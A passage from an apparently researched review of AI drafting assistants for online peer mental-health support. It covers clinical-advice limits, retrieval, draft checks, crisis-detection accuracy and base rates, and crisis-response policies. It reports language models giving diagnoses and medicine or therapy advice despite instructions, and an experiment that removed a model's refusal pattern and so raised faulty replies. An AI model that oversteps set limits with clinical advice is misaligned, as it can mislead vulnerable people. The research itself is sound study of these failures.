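Models also break explicit rules. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a system that talks to patients under instructions not to give individual medical advice. Its designers call instruction-following alone "an insufficient safeguard", because patients ask for a diagnosis and a helpful model may give one. In *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice*, researchers worked for 18 months with three psychologists and seven trained peer counsellors, compared 137 sessions with professional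 codes of conduct, and identified 15 kinds of violation. Those models were acting as counsellors, which invites more clinical talk than helping someone write a reply.

Adding examples of good answers to the prompt may do little to stop an assistant from recommending treatment. Li and colleagues gave models three highly rated answers to imitate, then asked questions designed to draw out mistakes. According to an AI judge, the share of answers that suggested therapy techniques rose from 93% to 95% for GPT-5 and from 25% to 40% for GPT-4. But the prompt also told the models to act as a professional therapist and did not forbid clinical advice. The experiment therefore shows that examples are a poor substitute for a rule, but it did not test how well a clear rule would work.

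### Retrieval from vetted resources

A model's memory is unreliable for addresses, eligibility rules and facts about medicines. With retrieval, the system searches a collection that people have checked, and the model writes its answer from the results.

In *PeerCoPilot*, Mo, Raman and colleagues (2025) built such a system with Collaborative Support Programs of New Jersey, the organisation behind the comic-strip workshops. One of the organisation's trained peer staff, called peer providers, types in a service user's situation. GPT-4 identifies what the person needs, and the system looks for similar entries among more than 1,300 resources that peer providers have vetted. For government benefits, GPT-4 extracts details such as age, income and savings, and ordinary formulas estimate whether the person is eligible. Other parts of the system propose goals and follow-up questions. GPT-4 then combines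 everything into one answer.

Nine of the fifteen peer providers in the evaluation and all six service users tried both PeerCoPilot and a plain GPT-4o mini without knowing which was which. All nine providers said they would use PeerCoPilot. Four of them thought it gave better resources, and one preferred the plain model's. The service users tended to prefer the plain model because it was simpler, though some of them worked through a translator.

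Retrieval made PeerCoPilot's answers more trustworthy, but their usefulness depended on what its database covered. In a separate check of two scenarios, peer providers had verified 92% of the resources PeerCoPilot gave, compared with 48% for the plain model. None of PeerCoPilot's links were bad, while 11% of the plain model's were. Experts rated the usefulness of PeerCoPilot's resources at 4.5 out of 5 in a scenario about physical therapy, compared with 4.1 for the plain model. In a scenario about housing, PeerCoPilot scored 3.7 and the plain model 4.4, because the database had few housing entries.

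Mo and colleagues did not test for clinical advice, and retrieval does little to prevent it. Even if a vetted leaflet about depression is accurate, attaching it to a reply implies that the seeker has depression, which vetting cannot establish. One PeerCoPilot test scenario describes an undiagnosed man whose experiences are "consistent with PTSD". If a system searches for PTSD services on that basis, a guess about his diagnosis shapes the answer before the model starts writing. The New Jersey specialist who feared that an AI would build on a false diagnosis described much the same failure.

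A peer support assistant could reduce the risk of diagnosing or recommending treatment by searching only for practical needs, such as housing or how to register with a doctor, and for conditions that the seeker says a clinician has diagnosed.

### A check on each draft

The last measure is to check the draft before the supporter sees it. In the system for patients, a second AI component screens all replies for individual medical advice and rewrites any that contain it, with at most three attempts so that the patient isn't kept waiting. Its instructions include a detailed definition of such advice and many examples, and the designers tuned them on conversations that medical students had labelled.

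Safety checks should be run on the assistant's draft reply rather than the user's post. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested filters that block risky medical questions before they reach the model. Blocked users get a standard refusal instead of a thoughtful one from the model, so the quality of the answers suffers. In peer support, such a filter would also block a post from someone who only mentions their own antidepressant.

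A check for health advice may miss a diagnosis, depending on how it defines advice. IBM's *OneShield* (2025) includes a classifier that labels a model's text as health advice when the text explicitly recommends a course of action. It should flag "stop taking your tablets" but could miss "you have ADHD", which contains no recommendation.

Developers could check an assistant's drafts with the method used in *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026), a test of how models handle psychiatric cases. A model extracts facts about an answer, such as whether it commits to a diagnosis, and fixed rules turn those facts into a verdict. The facts for an assistant's draft would include whether it names a disorder and whether the seeker has already reported that diagnosis. Developers could read the rules to see why a draft failed, although the model might still extract the facts wrongly.

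AI checkers may miss most of the advice they are meant to catch. Li and colleagues asked nine models to pick out sentences containing advice that only a licensed professional should give. Of the 61 sentences that at least two clinicians had flagged across the four sources of answers, the best model found 17 (28%). These models dated from 2025 or earlier and worked from a one-line definition, so a newer model with better instructions would probably do better.

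Clinicians disagree about what counts as medical advice. Of the 451 sentences that at least one clinician flagged, two or more clinicians flagged fewer than one in seven. A developer who uses a checker to find medical advice therefore needs to define the term for it.

### One draft through every stage

In another invented example, someone writes, "I've quit three jobs this year and I can't finish anything. My sister says I'm just lazy. Is she right?" A supporter who doesn't know what to say asks for a full draft of a reply. A general model might write, "You're not lazy. This sounds like undiagnosed ADHD, and medication can really help. I was the same until I got diagnosed."

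| Stage | What might happen to the draft |
|---|---|
| Narrow task | Nothing changes, because the supporter asked for a full draft. A tool limited to small revisions would have had less room to go wrong. |
| Training data | The tone becomes warmer. The ADHD guess stays, because peers often make such guesses. |
| Preference training | The guess may stay or grow longer if raters found that kind of answer useful. |
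| Written instructions | The disorder, the medicine and the invented memory go. "There may be a medical reason for this, and it's very treatable" replaces them. |
| Retrieval | The search matches "can't finish anything" to a vetted leaflet on adult ADHD and attaches it. |
| Output check | The check flags "very treatable" and the leaflet, and sends the draft back for a rewrite. |

To leave the clinical question to a doctor, the rewrite might read, "Quitting three jobs in a year sounds exhausting, and being called lazy must have hurt. What usually happens when you get stuck? If it keeps getting in your way, it might help to talk to a doctor."

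If the draft still fails the check after three rewrites, it is safest to show no draft and let the supporter write the reply. If the check misses the leaflet, the seeker may receive a diagnosis from it even though the reply doesn't state one.

### How much testing is enough?

A developer needs to test the system on difficult questions to find what kinds of mistake it makes, and on a random sample of ordinary posts to measure how often it makes them.

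For the first kind, Li and colleagues had ten clinicians write 120 realistic questions, each intended to provoke one of six faults, such as recommending a medicine. Five other practitioners judged nine models' answers. GPT-5 recommended specific medicines in 47% of answers to the medicine questions, suggested therapy techniques in 85% of answers to the therapy questions, and speculated about symptoms in 60% of answers to the symptom questions. GPT-4's figures were 0%, 20% and 45%. A newer model can be worse at keeping this limit, so developers should repeat their tests whenever they change models. The percentages don't predict how models would answer ordinary posts, because the questions were designed to provoke faults and the models had been told to act as therapists.

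For the second kind, a system can pass every test and still sometimes give clinical advice. If it does so in a proportion $p$ of its drafts, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound, the highest failure rate that a clean result leaves plausible, which is about $3/n$.

After 300 tests without a failure, the failure rate could still be 1%. At that rate, an assistant that writes 30,000 drafts would make about 300 bad suggestions. Lowering that upper bound to 0.1% takes 3,000 tests without a failure. The tests must also be independent and typical of what the community posts, so 300 rewordings of the same post about panic attacks would not count as 300 tests.

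The calculation also assumes that whoever scores the tests notices every failure. If an AI judge catches only 28% of failures, as the best one in CounselBench did, the upper bound on the failure rate after 300 tests with no detected failures rises from 1% to about 3.6%. That could mean more than 1,000 bad suggestions in 30,000 drafts.

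## How well can software tell that someone is in crisis?

An assistant has to recognise a possible crisis before it can treat it differently from an ordinary post. Software can do this by matching words, learning from labelled examples, or using a language model to grade the risk.

A word list flags any post that contains a term such as "suicide". It needs little computing power, and anyone can see why it flagged a post, but it ignores context. To give two invented examples, it might flag "This commute is killing me", but it would not flag "I've found a home for my cat and written to everyone, and I finally feel calm", which someone preparing to die might write.

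A trained classifier learns from posts that people have sorted, for example into crisis and no crisis. It scores each new post and flags those above a chosen threshold. Because it learns from whole posts, it can pick up patterns that a list of terms misses. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (Ma, El Hachem and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of text-based crisis counselling in which a neural network missed fewer at-risk clients than a model that counted words.

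A general language model needs no labelled examples. The developer describes the risk levels in a prompt and asks the model to choose one. It may connect the cat, the letters and the calm, but its answers can change when the developer rewords the prompt or switches models.

Developers can also combine methods. Areias, Botelho and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support*, used a small classifier to flag messages and a second model to recheck each flag. The second model removed false alarms caused by exaggeration or accounts of past events, but it could not catch anyone the classifier had missed because it received only flagged messages.

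### What counts as a correct answer?

Researchers score a detector by how well it matches labels on posts, and some labels are better evidence of a crisis than others. If the label is a keyword, a high score shows only that the software can find the word. A crowdsourced label records whether ordinary readers found a post worrying. The forum a post comes from is also a poor label, because it may not match the label clinicians choose, as Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues (2025) note in *CRADLE Bench*.

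Clinicians' ratings are better, but clinicians disagree, especially about serious cases. Thomas, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model performance versus human expert ratings*, had four psychologists rate 100 chat histories from krisenchat, a German crisis service for young people. Their agreement was 0.91 for identifying low-risk cases and 0.63 for high-risk ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

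Ideally, crisis detectors would be tested against later events, such as suicide attempts. Researchers who study anonymous posts can seldom find out what happened next, so they use ratings instead. A detector with 90% sensitivity in such a study catches 90% of the posts that raters considered risky, not necessarily 90% of the people who will attempt suicide. Some people whom clinicians rate as high-risk never attempt suicide, and some who do attempt it showed no sign in their writing. Ma and colleagues state that their model at best reproduces the judgement of helpline staff, including their mistakes, and does not predict suicidal behaviour. They also cite a Swedish review that found no suicide-risk questionnaire accurate enough to use on its own.

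### Why rare crises produce many false alarms

A detector's sensitivity is the share of real crises it flags, and its specificity is the share of other posts it leaves alone. Suppose 2% of a forum's 10,000 posts show acute risk, and the detector has 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity. It flags 180 of the 200 risky posts and misses 20. It also flags 5% of the other 9,800, which makes 490 false alarms. Only 180 of its 670 flags, about 27%, are correct.

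In general, if $p$ is the share of posts that show acute risk, $s$ the sensitivity and $c$ the specificity, then

$$
\text{share of flags that are right} = \frac{s\,p}{s\,p + (1-c)(1-p)}
$$

In 10,000 posts on a forum where 40% show acute risk, about 92% of the same detector's flags are right, but it misses 400 acute-risk posts. The table covers 10,000 posts on each forum and adds a stricter and a looser threshold, with invented but plausible figures.

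| Posts at acute risk | Threshold (sensitivity / specificity) | Caught | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | Strict (70% / 99%) | 140 | 60 | 98 | 59% |
| 2% | Middle (90% / 95%) | 180 | 20 | 490 | 27% |
| 2% | Loose (97% / 85%) | 194 | 6 | 1,470 | 12% |
| 40% | Strict (70% / 99%) | 2,800 | 1,200 | 60 | 98% |
| 40% | Middle (90% / 95%) | 3,600 | 400 | 300 | 92% |
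| 40% | Loose (97% / 85%) | 3,880 | 120 | 900 | 81% |

Moving from the middle threshold to the loose one catches 14 more posts on the first forum but adds 980 false alarms, or 70 for each extra catch. On the second forum, it adds about two false alarms for each extra catch. A threshold that suits r/SuicideWatch could therefore swamp a general forum with false alarms, and supporters might start ignoring flags that are nearly always wrong. The right setting also depends on what a flag does, since a mistaken private prompt to reread the post does less harm than a mistaken message to the seeker.

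Published results can look better than those a forum would get, because test sets usually contain a far higher share of crises than ordinary traffic. For example, *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset* (2025) reports 96.7% sensitivity and 97.8% specificity for suicide, with 87.5% of flags correct. Its error counts imply that about one test case in seven concerned suicide. If only 2% did, about 47% of the filter's flags would be correct. Many studies do not give the figures needed for this calculation. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) found that most evaluations do not report sensitivity and specificity at clinically meaningful thresholds.

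### Accuracy on posts labelled by clinicians

Byun and colleagues built one of the more realistic tests, using 600 Reddit posts labelled by psychologists and a social worker. Their definition of a crisis is broader than acute risk and covers self-harm, suicidal ideation, rape, domestic violence, sexual harassment and child abuse. Each label also records whether the problem is past or ongoing.

Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 each labelled 82% of posts exactly as the clinicians had, and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 78%. A majority vote of the three reached 84.5%. The best open model tested without further training, gpt-oss-120b, reached 76.5%. A model that recognised a crisis but put it in the past counted as wrong, so these figures are not sensitivities. They may also slightly overstate the models' accuracy, because a psychologist rechecked the labels of 131 posts on which GPT and Claude had disagreed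 with the original raters. Corrections could therefore move the labels towards these models but hardly ever away from them.

The models had trouble distinguishing active suicidal ideation, which involves intent or a plan, from a passive wish to be dead. Clinicians labelled a post containing "I hope I die in my sleep" as passive, but GPT-5 labelled it active and Claude labelled it both. An assistant that often made this mistake would treat many long-standing wishes to be dead as emergencies.

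Gemini returned no answer for 14 of the 600 posts because a content filter blocked them. A developer who relies on an outside model needs to decide how to handle such posts, since treating a missing answer as a sign of no risk would be dangerous.

Areias and colleagues tested their two-step system on some of the same Reddit posts, measuring only whether it could tell self-harm posts from safe ones. It had 88% sensitivity and 94% specificity. The researchers work for Sword Health, which would benefit from a good result, but the figures are in the same range as those in the worked example. On a forum with 2% acute risk, about 23% of the system's flags would be correct.

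### Indirect wording, slang and other languages

People often write about suicide without naming it. For *Can Large Language Models Identify Implicit Suicidal Ideation?* (2025), Li, Yang and colleagues had a language model write 1,308 texts that only hint at it, such as one about someone staring at a blank screen after a factory closure. They kept a text only if two people agreed that it contained suicidal ideation. Eight widely used models struggled to detect the hints and reply suitably. But real people may hint differently from a language model. Every text also contained ideation, so the test could not measure how many false alarms a more sensitive model would raise.

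*Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide* used patients' written accounts of themselves and found suicide risk harder to detect than depression. Given one patient at risk of suicide and one not, the best general model ranked the at-risk patient higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Slang changes faster than word lists do. *Stronger Together* (2025) gives "unalive" as an example of a word people use to get past automated moderation. Once moderators know the word, they can easily add it to a list, but members can then invent another. A language model may work out what a new term means from its context, though the same term can appear in a joke. Byun and colleagues mention work on teaching models to separate casual remarks from serious intent, partly through emoji.

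Much less evidence exists for languages other than English. *Large Language Models for Mental Health* (2026) calls them underexplored and tests detection in Arabic, Bengali, Spanish, Portuguese, Russian and Thai. Ma and colleagues trained models on transcripts of calls to Lebanon's suicide prevention helpline, both in Levantine Arabic and in English translation, then tested them on 60 calls. The helpline's operators, who ask standard questions about suicidal thoughts and record the answers, had rated 18 of those calls high-risk.

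| Model | High-risk calls found, of 18 | False alarms, of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| Arabic, untrained | 0 | 0 |
| Arabic, trained | 12 | 3 |
| English translation, untrained | 11 | 6 |
| English translation, trained | 16 | 6 |

The untrained Arabic model flagged no calls as high-risk, yet was 70% accurate because 70% of the calls were not high-risk. Accuracy alone can make a useless detector look acceptable. Translation seems to have helped, but with only 18 high-risk calls, the difference between the trained models could be chance. Vaguer suicidal thoughts were harder to identify than plans or intent, probably because callers express them in much the same words as general distress. The calls were spoken and lasted five to ten minutes, so the results may not apply to short Arabic posts.

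### Conversations that worsen over several messages

In a live chat, someone may start by describing a bad day at work and half an hour later mention wanting to die. A detector that analyzes each message separately can miss the change.

Areias and colleagues tested their system on 662 conversations between chatbots and simulated patients, whose stories came from Reddit posts. The system used all earlier messages as context. Measured against psychologists' judgments, it had 92% sensitivity and 85% specificity, and it did no worse in longer conversations. Sensitivity was about the same for self-harm and harm to others, although the researchers had rewritten the harm-to-others stories from the point of view of the person making the threat. Three-quarters of the test conversations contained risk. If only 2% of 10,000 conversations did, the same sensitivity and specificity would produce 184 correct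 flags and 1,470 false alarms.

The psychologists agreed more on whether a conversation became risky than on when it did. When they chose different moments, those moments were about two turns apart on average. *DistressBench* (2026), a test of how chatbots handle simulated crises, also reports that clinicians' turn-by-turn safety labels were unreliable. A delay of two messages may therefore be no worse than the difference between two professionals' judgments, but the person typing still has to wait.

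Real histories can be much longer. In the krisenchat sample, the typical young person at very high risk had sent 370 messages. Thomas and colleagues used Mixtral-8x7B, an open model from 2023, to check up to five excerpts at a time for 16 risk factors. The model identified 31% of the very-high-risk cases with the best prompt and 6% with the simplest. In one case, its output included the person's confirmation of a suicide plan but ended with the conclusion that they had expressed no current suicidal ideation. Newer models should make fewer errors of this kind, but any system that reads only excerpts can miss a warning elsewhere in the history.

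### Posts on r/SuicideWatch

A developer could also look for the feelings thought to lead to suicide, rather than for statements of intent. Shimgekar, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Suicidal Ideation in Online Spaces*, tried this on 59,607 posts from r/SuicideWatch, written between May 2023 and February 2024. They used the interpersonal theory of suicide, which holds that lethal behaviour is most likely when three things come together:

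- thwarted belongingness, the feeling of being alone and uncared for
- perceived burdensomeness, the belief that others would be better off without you
- acquired capability, a reduced fear of death and greater tolerance of pain, often after earlier self-harm or attempts

The researchers began with phrases from the literature on the theory and with classifiers trained on other data, including crowd-labelled hate speech as a rough first guide to self-hate. Software then scored how similar each post was in meaning to the phrases and labelled the post if its score passed 0.60. Psychologists on the team vetted new phrases before adding them.

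By this measure, 13.7% of posts showed thwarted belongingness, 5.8% perceived burdensomeness and 3.3% acquired capability. The researchers called the 2.5% with all three "lethally suicidal". These posts often mentioned planning, earlier attempts, weakness and pain. Requests for support or validation appeared alongside all three risk factors, so someone who posts for support can also be in danger.

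The label "lethally suicidal" is stronger than the evidence for it. Psychologists on the team agreed with 88 to 94% of the classifications, but nobody assessed the people who wrote the posts or knew what happened to them. About three-quarters of the posts labelled with acquired capability also had both other factors. The theory might explain this, but so might overlap between the phrases. Moderators may also have removed the most urgent posts before the researchers collected any. The 2.5% does show how much the base rate depends on the definition. With a strict enough criterion, even a forum about suicide may have a base rate closer to the 2% example than the 40% one.

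The researchers then had GPT-4o answer 2,000 of the posts. The prompt contained either the post alone, the post and its risk category, or the post, its risk category and a description of good supportive replies. GPT-4o's answers averaged 235 to 324 words, compared with 55 for members' replies, and were more formal and more similar to one another. A classifier scored them slightly lower than members' replies for empathy when the prompt contained only the post, and equal to them when it contained all three elements.

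Psychologists on the team reviewed the answers to 200 posts and found none overtly harmful. But GPT-4o did not always offer crisis help when a post mentioned an earlier suicide attempt or a method, and it sometimes recommended professional help to people who had just described being let down by it. When given only the post, it occasionally kept the conversation going without suggesting professional support. The reviewers knew how the study worked, and GPT-4o is now an old model. Still, a sympathetic draft doesn't show that the model has detected a crisis, so developers need to test detection separately from writing.

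### How services flag risk

Some crisis services still rely on people for judgements that software might one day assist. At Kids Help Phone in Canada, responders label each text conversation by hand afterwards, using 19 categories of issue. *Keyphrase Generative Representation of Youth Crisis Conversations Beyond Static Taxonomies* (2026) describes the work as time-consuming. The labels record what a conversation was about, but a supervisor cannot tell from them alone who needs help first.

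Ma and colleagues suggest that a model could help the Lebanese helpline by picking out calls for a supervisor to review, ranking callers for follow-up or reminding operators to finish the risk questions. Before the helpline uses a model this way, they want it tested on every call as it arrives, and they want staff to have an estimate of how many extra reviews to expect each week. A peer community would need the same estimate, since volunteers may have to do the reviewing.

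*Beyond Simulations* (2026) studied a chatbot already in use, where a classifier can display a banner with crisis resources. Checking only the flagged conversations would not reveal the crises the classifier missed, so clinicians also reviewed 600 conversations drawn at random from 20,000, without knowing what the software had decided. Even if such a review found no missed crises, the 3/n upper bound (3/600) would still allow misses in 0.5% of all conversations. If 2% of conversations involve a crisis, the classifier could be missing a quarter of them. A forum can use the same method on posts, but it would need a larger sample to be confident that its software misses few crises.

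### What a false alarm costs the person who posted

Ma and colleagues argue that missing a high-risk caller is far worse than an unnecessary review, which takes a supervisor a few minutes. This is a good argument for a low threshold for flagging callers when only staff see the flag. A false alarm has different consequences when the seeker sees the result, for instance as a helpline number in place of a reply. Areias and colleagues warn that needless escalation may disrupt support, damage trust or lead people to disengage.

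Regular members would often see false alarms. At 95% specificity, someone who writes 20 ordinary posts has a 64% chance of triggering at least one, if the errors are independent. They probably aren't, because a detector that misclassifies someone's dark humour once is likely to do it again, so some members would never see a false alarm and others would see one nearly every time they posted.

Those members may learn to hide what they feel. *Interpersonal Theory of Suicide as a Lens to Examine Suicidal Ideation* (2025), a preprint of the r/SuicideWatch study, notes that people already under-report suicidal thoughts in formal assessments because of stigma, fear of judgement or a wish to avoid being hospitalised against their will. People also use words like "unalive" to avoid detection by software. It is not known how many seekers would hide their feelings because of a crisis detector, but each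 one who did would make the detector less sensitive. Tests on old posts would not reveal this loss, and peer supporters might also miss the danger.

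## What should an assistant do when someone may be in crisis?

Once software has flagged a post, a platform has four main options. It can withdraw the assistant, so the supporter gets no help with that reply. It can replace drafts with fixed guidance that clinicians wrote in advance. It can let the assistant keep drafting, under instructions that match the level of risk. Or it can hand the post to a trained moderator. Many flags are false alarms, so the platform's choice will also affect people who are distressed but not in crisis.

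Designers have made different choices. HAILEY's designers kept high-risk posts away from it, while LLUMI's designers trained it on posts from r/SuicideWatch. A platform may have less choice if local law requires a particular crisis procedure.

### One post under four policies

In an invented example, someone writes at 2 a.m., "I can't see the point of another week like this. The kids would be better off without me. Does anyone else get like this?" Another member has typed "Don't say that! Your kids need you" and asks the assistant for help. The reply is well meant, but a parent who already feels like a burden may read it as a reproach.

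| Policy | What the supporter sees | What the seeker sees |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal | Their own unfinished reply, and a notice that writing help is off for this post | "Don't say that! Your kids need you", or something better, or nothing |
| Fixed guidance | A short card: respond to what they said, ask directly about suicide, give a helpline, report the post | A reply in the supporter's own words, probably slower and less polished |
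| Risk-matched drafting | A draft: "You sound worn out, and as if you've started to feel like a burden. When you say the kids would be better off without you, are you thinking about ending your life? If you're in the US, you can call or text 988 at any hour, or call 911 if you're in danger now. Is there someone who could be with you tonight?" | That draft, edited or not, under the supporter's name |
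| Handover | A notice that the post has gone to a moderator, and that the supporter may still reply | A private message from the moderator, when one is free |

Handover is probably the right choice where trained people are available. But many communities have nobody available overnight, and even Mind has only one moderator on duty at a time. Handing over a post when nobody is there to read it may be worse than not handing it over, because the supporter may step back, believing that someone else is dealing with it. A platform should therefore tell the supporter whether a moderator has opened the post, not only that the software has sent it.

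It is also unclear how much more a trained person helps than a list of services does. *Social Media–Based Professional Intervention vs Resource Provision for Youth With Suicidal Ideation* (Morgiève, Manon and colleagues, 2026) is the protocol for a French trial that compares the two, but the trial has no results yet.

A platform can combine these policies, for example by alerting a moderator and showing the supporter a card until the moderator arrives. The main disagreement is over whether the AI should write anything in the meantime.

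### What withdrawal protects and what it costs

The case for withdrawal is that nobody can guarantee what a model will write, and a clumsy draft might do far more harm to someone close to suicide than to someone asking about lunch breaks. Withdrawal also avoids the risk that the seeker later learns that software wrote the words they relied on during the crisis.

Someone still has to answer a post from a person who may be in crisis. *Risk and Refusal* (Goel, Shimgekar and colleagues, 2026) reports that 19.5% of the 59,607 r/SuicideWatch posts in its source data had no comments. This doesn't show that writing help would have brought replies. However, the young Tellmi users who stayed silent did so partly because they feared making someone worse, and a notice implying that a post is too dangerous for the software would do little to reassure them.

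Withdrawing the assistant keeps AI text out of the reply only if supporters then write it without AI. Some will turn to a general chatbot instead, which is probably the worst available outcome.

When an assistant withdraws by declining to draft a reply, the seeker sees no refusal and the supporter can still write something kind, whereas a chatbot that answers "I can't help with that" to someone who says they want to die has turned that person away. So evidence that refusals hurt people who talk to chatbots doesn't count directly against withdrawal. It matters more for assistants that keep drafting, since a hurried supporter might post a draft that does little more than tell the seeker to talk to somebody else.

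### Telling a model how to respond

Goel and colleagues tested whether instructions make a model's replies safer. They gave eight models 1,504 posts from r/SuicideWatch and about 1,700 posts from two other collections of social media posts about self-harm. Each model answered each post under four conditions: with the post alone, with labels describing its signs of risk, with a protocol that clinicians on the team helped write, and with both.

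The protocol has three levels of risk. When the model had no labels, it chose the level itself.

| Level | When it applies | What the reply should do |
|---|---|---|
| Crisis | Thoughts of suicide or of wanting to die, a plan, intent or a past attempt. Also applies if the writer feels like a burden, feels disconnected from others and has less fear of death or pain | State concern plainly, acknowledge the distress briefly, give the emergency number and 988, urge contact with a trusted person who can be there, and ask whether the writer is safe now |
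| Elevated | Hopelessness, or two of those last three signs (self-hate counts as feeling like a burden) | Respond to the particular feelings, ask directly about suicidal thoughts, mention 988 and 911, and encourage contact with a trusted person or professional |
| Standard | Anything else | Offer empathy and practical help, and leave suicide out unless the post calls for it |

A crisis reply should be "a brief safety bridge to real human help, not counselling". It should be under about 150 words and contain no advice or coping exercises. The parent's post would probably count as elevated because it expresses hopelessness. If it also said "I want to die", it would count as a crisis.

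At every level, the model must never claim that it has alerted anyone or will do so, and must never promise confidentiality or a particular outcome. The first rule matters even more for an assistant than for a chatbot, because an assistant drafts in the supporter's voice. "I've told the moderators" is false unless the supporter has reported the post, and a seeker who believes it may wait for help that isn't coming.

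Another AI model, GPT-5-nano, then checked the replies for 29 possible faults, such as missing a sign of suicide risk, agreeing with a harmful belief or giving a wrong resource. The table shows how often replies to r/SuicideWatch posts had at least one fault, for three of the eight models.

| What the model received | GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemini-3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post only | 39.4% | 55.5% | 17.8% |
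| Post and risk labels | 56.7% | 71.8% | 18.6% |
| Post and protocol | 3.1% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Post, labels and protocol | 2.5% | 2.7% | 1.9% |

Labels alone made four of the eight models significantly worse on these posts and none significantly better. This may be partly because the prompt told models not to mention the labels, which may have led some to avoid naming the danger. A developer who connects a crisis detector to a drafting model therefore also has to tell the model what to do when the detector flags a post.

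The protocol significantly reduced faults in 22 of 24 comparisons between models and datasets, and in all 24 when the model was also given the risk level. One exception was Gemini on posts from X, where 16.9% of replies had faults without the protocol and 16.5% had them with it. Gemini's failures to notice distress rose from 7.8% to 15.2%. Faults fell to 2.1% when the researchers supplied the risk level. Gemini may have judged many of these posts to be standard and then followed the instruction not to raise suicide, which is one way a risk-matched policy can fail.

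Making a model more willing to talk did not have the same effect. The researchers removed a pattern of internal activity linked to refusing harmful requests from two models. On r/SuicideWatch posts chosen to include many that drew refusals, the models refused less often, but the share of faulty replies rose from 45% to 71% in one and from 48% to 72% in the other.

These results are good evidence for using the protocol over an uninstructed model, but weaker evidence for letting an assistant draft replies in a crisis. The protocol's instructions covered much of what the checklist scores, so part of the improvement shows only that the models followed instructions. An AI scored the replies, and no seeker read them. The posts were already about suicide or self-harm, so the study provides little evidence of how often a model using the protocol would bring up suicide with someone who was only sad.

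A peer community would also need to change parts of the protocol. It treats any past attempt as a crisis, but in peer support people often mention an old attempt to show they understand. A member who writes "I tried to end my life ten years ago, and I'm glad I'm still here" doesn't need an emergency number. At the elevated level, the protocol also allows a grounding exercise, in which the reader names things they can see, touch and hear. An assistant that keeps to the limit on therapy techniques should leave this exercise out.

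### What clinicians look for in a reply

Clinicians have also judged AI replies themselves. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, had 43 American therapists and trainees play fictional clients in conversation with OLMo-2-32b, an open model. Each client made seven statements, and each statement introduced one risk factor, such as losing a job, feeling hopeless or having attempted suicide. The therapists put the statements in their own words and marked 829 replies against five criteria:

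- Naming the risk means saying what the danger is, not just expressing sympathy or listing a helpline. In a first reply, the model had an estimated 85% chance of doing this after a mention of past self-harm, but only 27% after a mention of past suicidal thoughts.
- Nearly all replies showed empathy.
- Nearly all encouraged the person to seek help from someone.
- Only 41% gave a specific resource, such as a named helpline.
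- Only 14% invited the person to go on talking about the problem.

The invitations also became rarer as the client disclosed more. By the seventh message, the model was 16% as likely to include one as it was at the start. Judd and colleagues argue that a person who has just said the hardest things may experience this as withdrawal or stigma.

The scores come from one model, and the therapists followed a script regardless of what it wrote back. Some of the low scores are also less worrying than they look, since a person who says only that they have lost their job doesn't need a crisis line. But the pattern still matters for drafting, because a supporter who is relieved to have something to send may not notice when a draft that is kind and recommends help also ends the conversation.

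An assistant could check a supporter's reply against the five criteria without writing any of it. For example, "Don't say that! Your kids need you" shows some concern but doesn't name the risk, suggest help or invite an answer. The assistant could point this out and leave the wording to the supporter. This would give an untrained person more help than a general card with fixed guidance, but less than a drafted reply.

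Supporters may resist the advice to name the risk because they worry that asking about suicide will put the idea in someone's head. Judd and colleagues cite a review which found that asking in clinical settings does not induce suicidal thoughts and may reduce them. Peers on a forum are not clinicians, so this finding doesn't settle how they should ask, but it weakens the main reason for avoiding the question.

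A peer supporter should invite someone to say more only if they will be there to read the answer. "Are you safe right now?" is a good question from a volunteer in a live chat, but on a forum the person asking may go to bed before the reply comes. An assistant can't know how long the supporter will stay online, so it should ask them before suggesting the question. A supporter who has to leave soon could write "I have to sleep soon, but I'll look here at eight", which is less comforting than "I'm here for you" but easier to keep to.

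### How the seeker may feel about AI help

A draft that passes every safety check could still hurt a seeker who learns that an AI wrote it. In *The Role of AI in Peer Support for Young People* (2024), Young, Jawara and colleagues asked young people to judge human and AI replies to requests for help. According to *I Said Things I Needed to Hear Myself* (2025), the young people preferred AI replies for everyday concerns but strongly favoured human ones in emotionally charged or crisis situations, such as suicidal thoughts.

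This is evidence against using AI drafts in a crisis, but it isn't conclusive. Models have improved a great deal since 2024, and judging a reply to someone else's message is different from receiving one during a crisis. The reply that people like best also may not be the one that gets them to safety. Finally, the participants compared human replies with AI replies, while an assisted reply is a mixture of the two.

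Whether a seeker chose AI support may matter as much as how the reply is worded. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) reports experiments in which 944 people shared something with a human or an AI in live conversation, and its main finding is in the title. A seeker who receives an AI-drafted reply has not chosen AI support and may not know about it. The study compared humans with AI partners, not with humans who had AI help, so it can't show how large the effect would be when an assistant helps a person reply. But Kim and colleagues reached a related conclusion about PeerPen, that the process of writing a reply affects what it means as an act of support. Someone who feels like a burden may take AI drafting as evidence that they weren't worth a person's effort.

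The peer supporters interviewed for *I Said Things I Needed to Hear Myself* were open to AI in general but did not want it used in emotionally intensive exchanges without human oversight. They also suggested scripts for difficult situations and message templates they could edit. These seem close to fixed guidance, which has the advantage that clinicians can check every word before anyone uses it.

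Fixed text can feel impersonal too. People who texted Shout disliked conversations in which volunteers stuck closely to the example messages. A card is therefore more useful if it lists what to cover and leaves most of the wording to the supporter. The exceptions are phone numbers and statements about what a service does, which the supporter should copy exactly.

No trial seems to have compared the four policies among people in crisis. Until one does, a reasonable default is fixed guidance with a check on the supporter's own reply, plus handover wherever a moderator is actually available. This gives an untrained supporter guidance to follow, and the seeker still gets a reply written by a person. Risk-matched drafting might be better, especially for supporters who would otherwise say nothing. A platform that wants to try it should first find out how seekers feel about it.

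### Do people use the services they are referred to?

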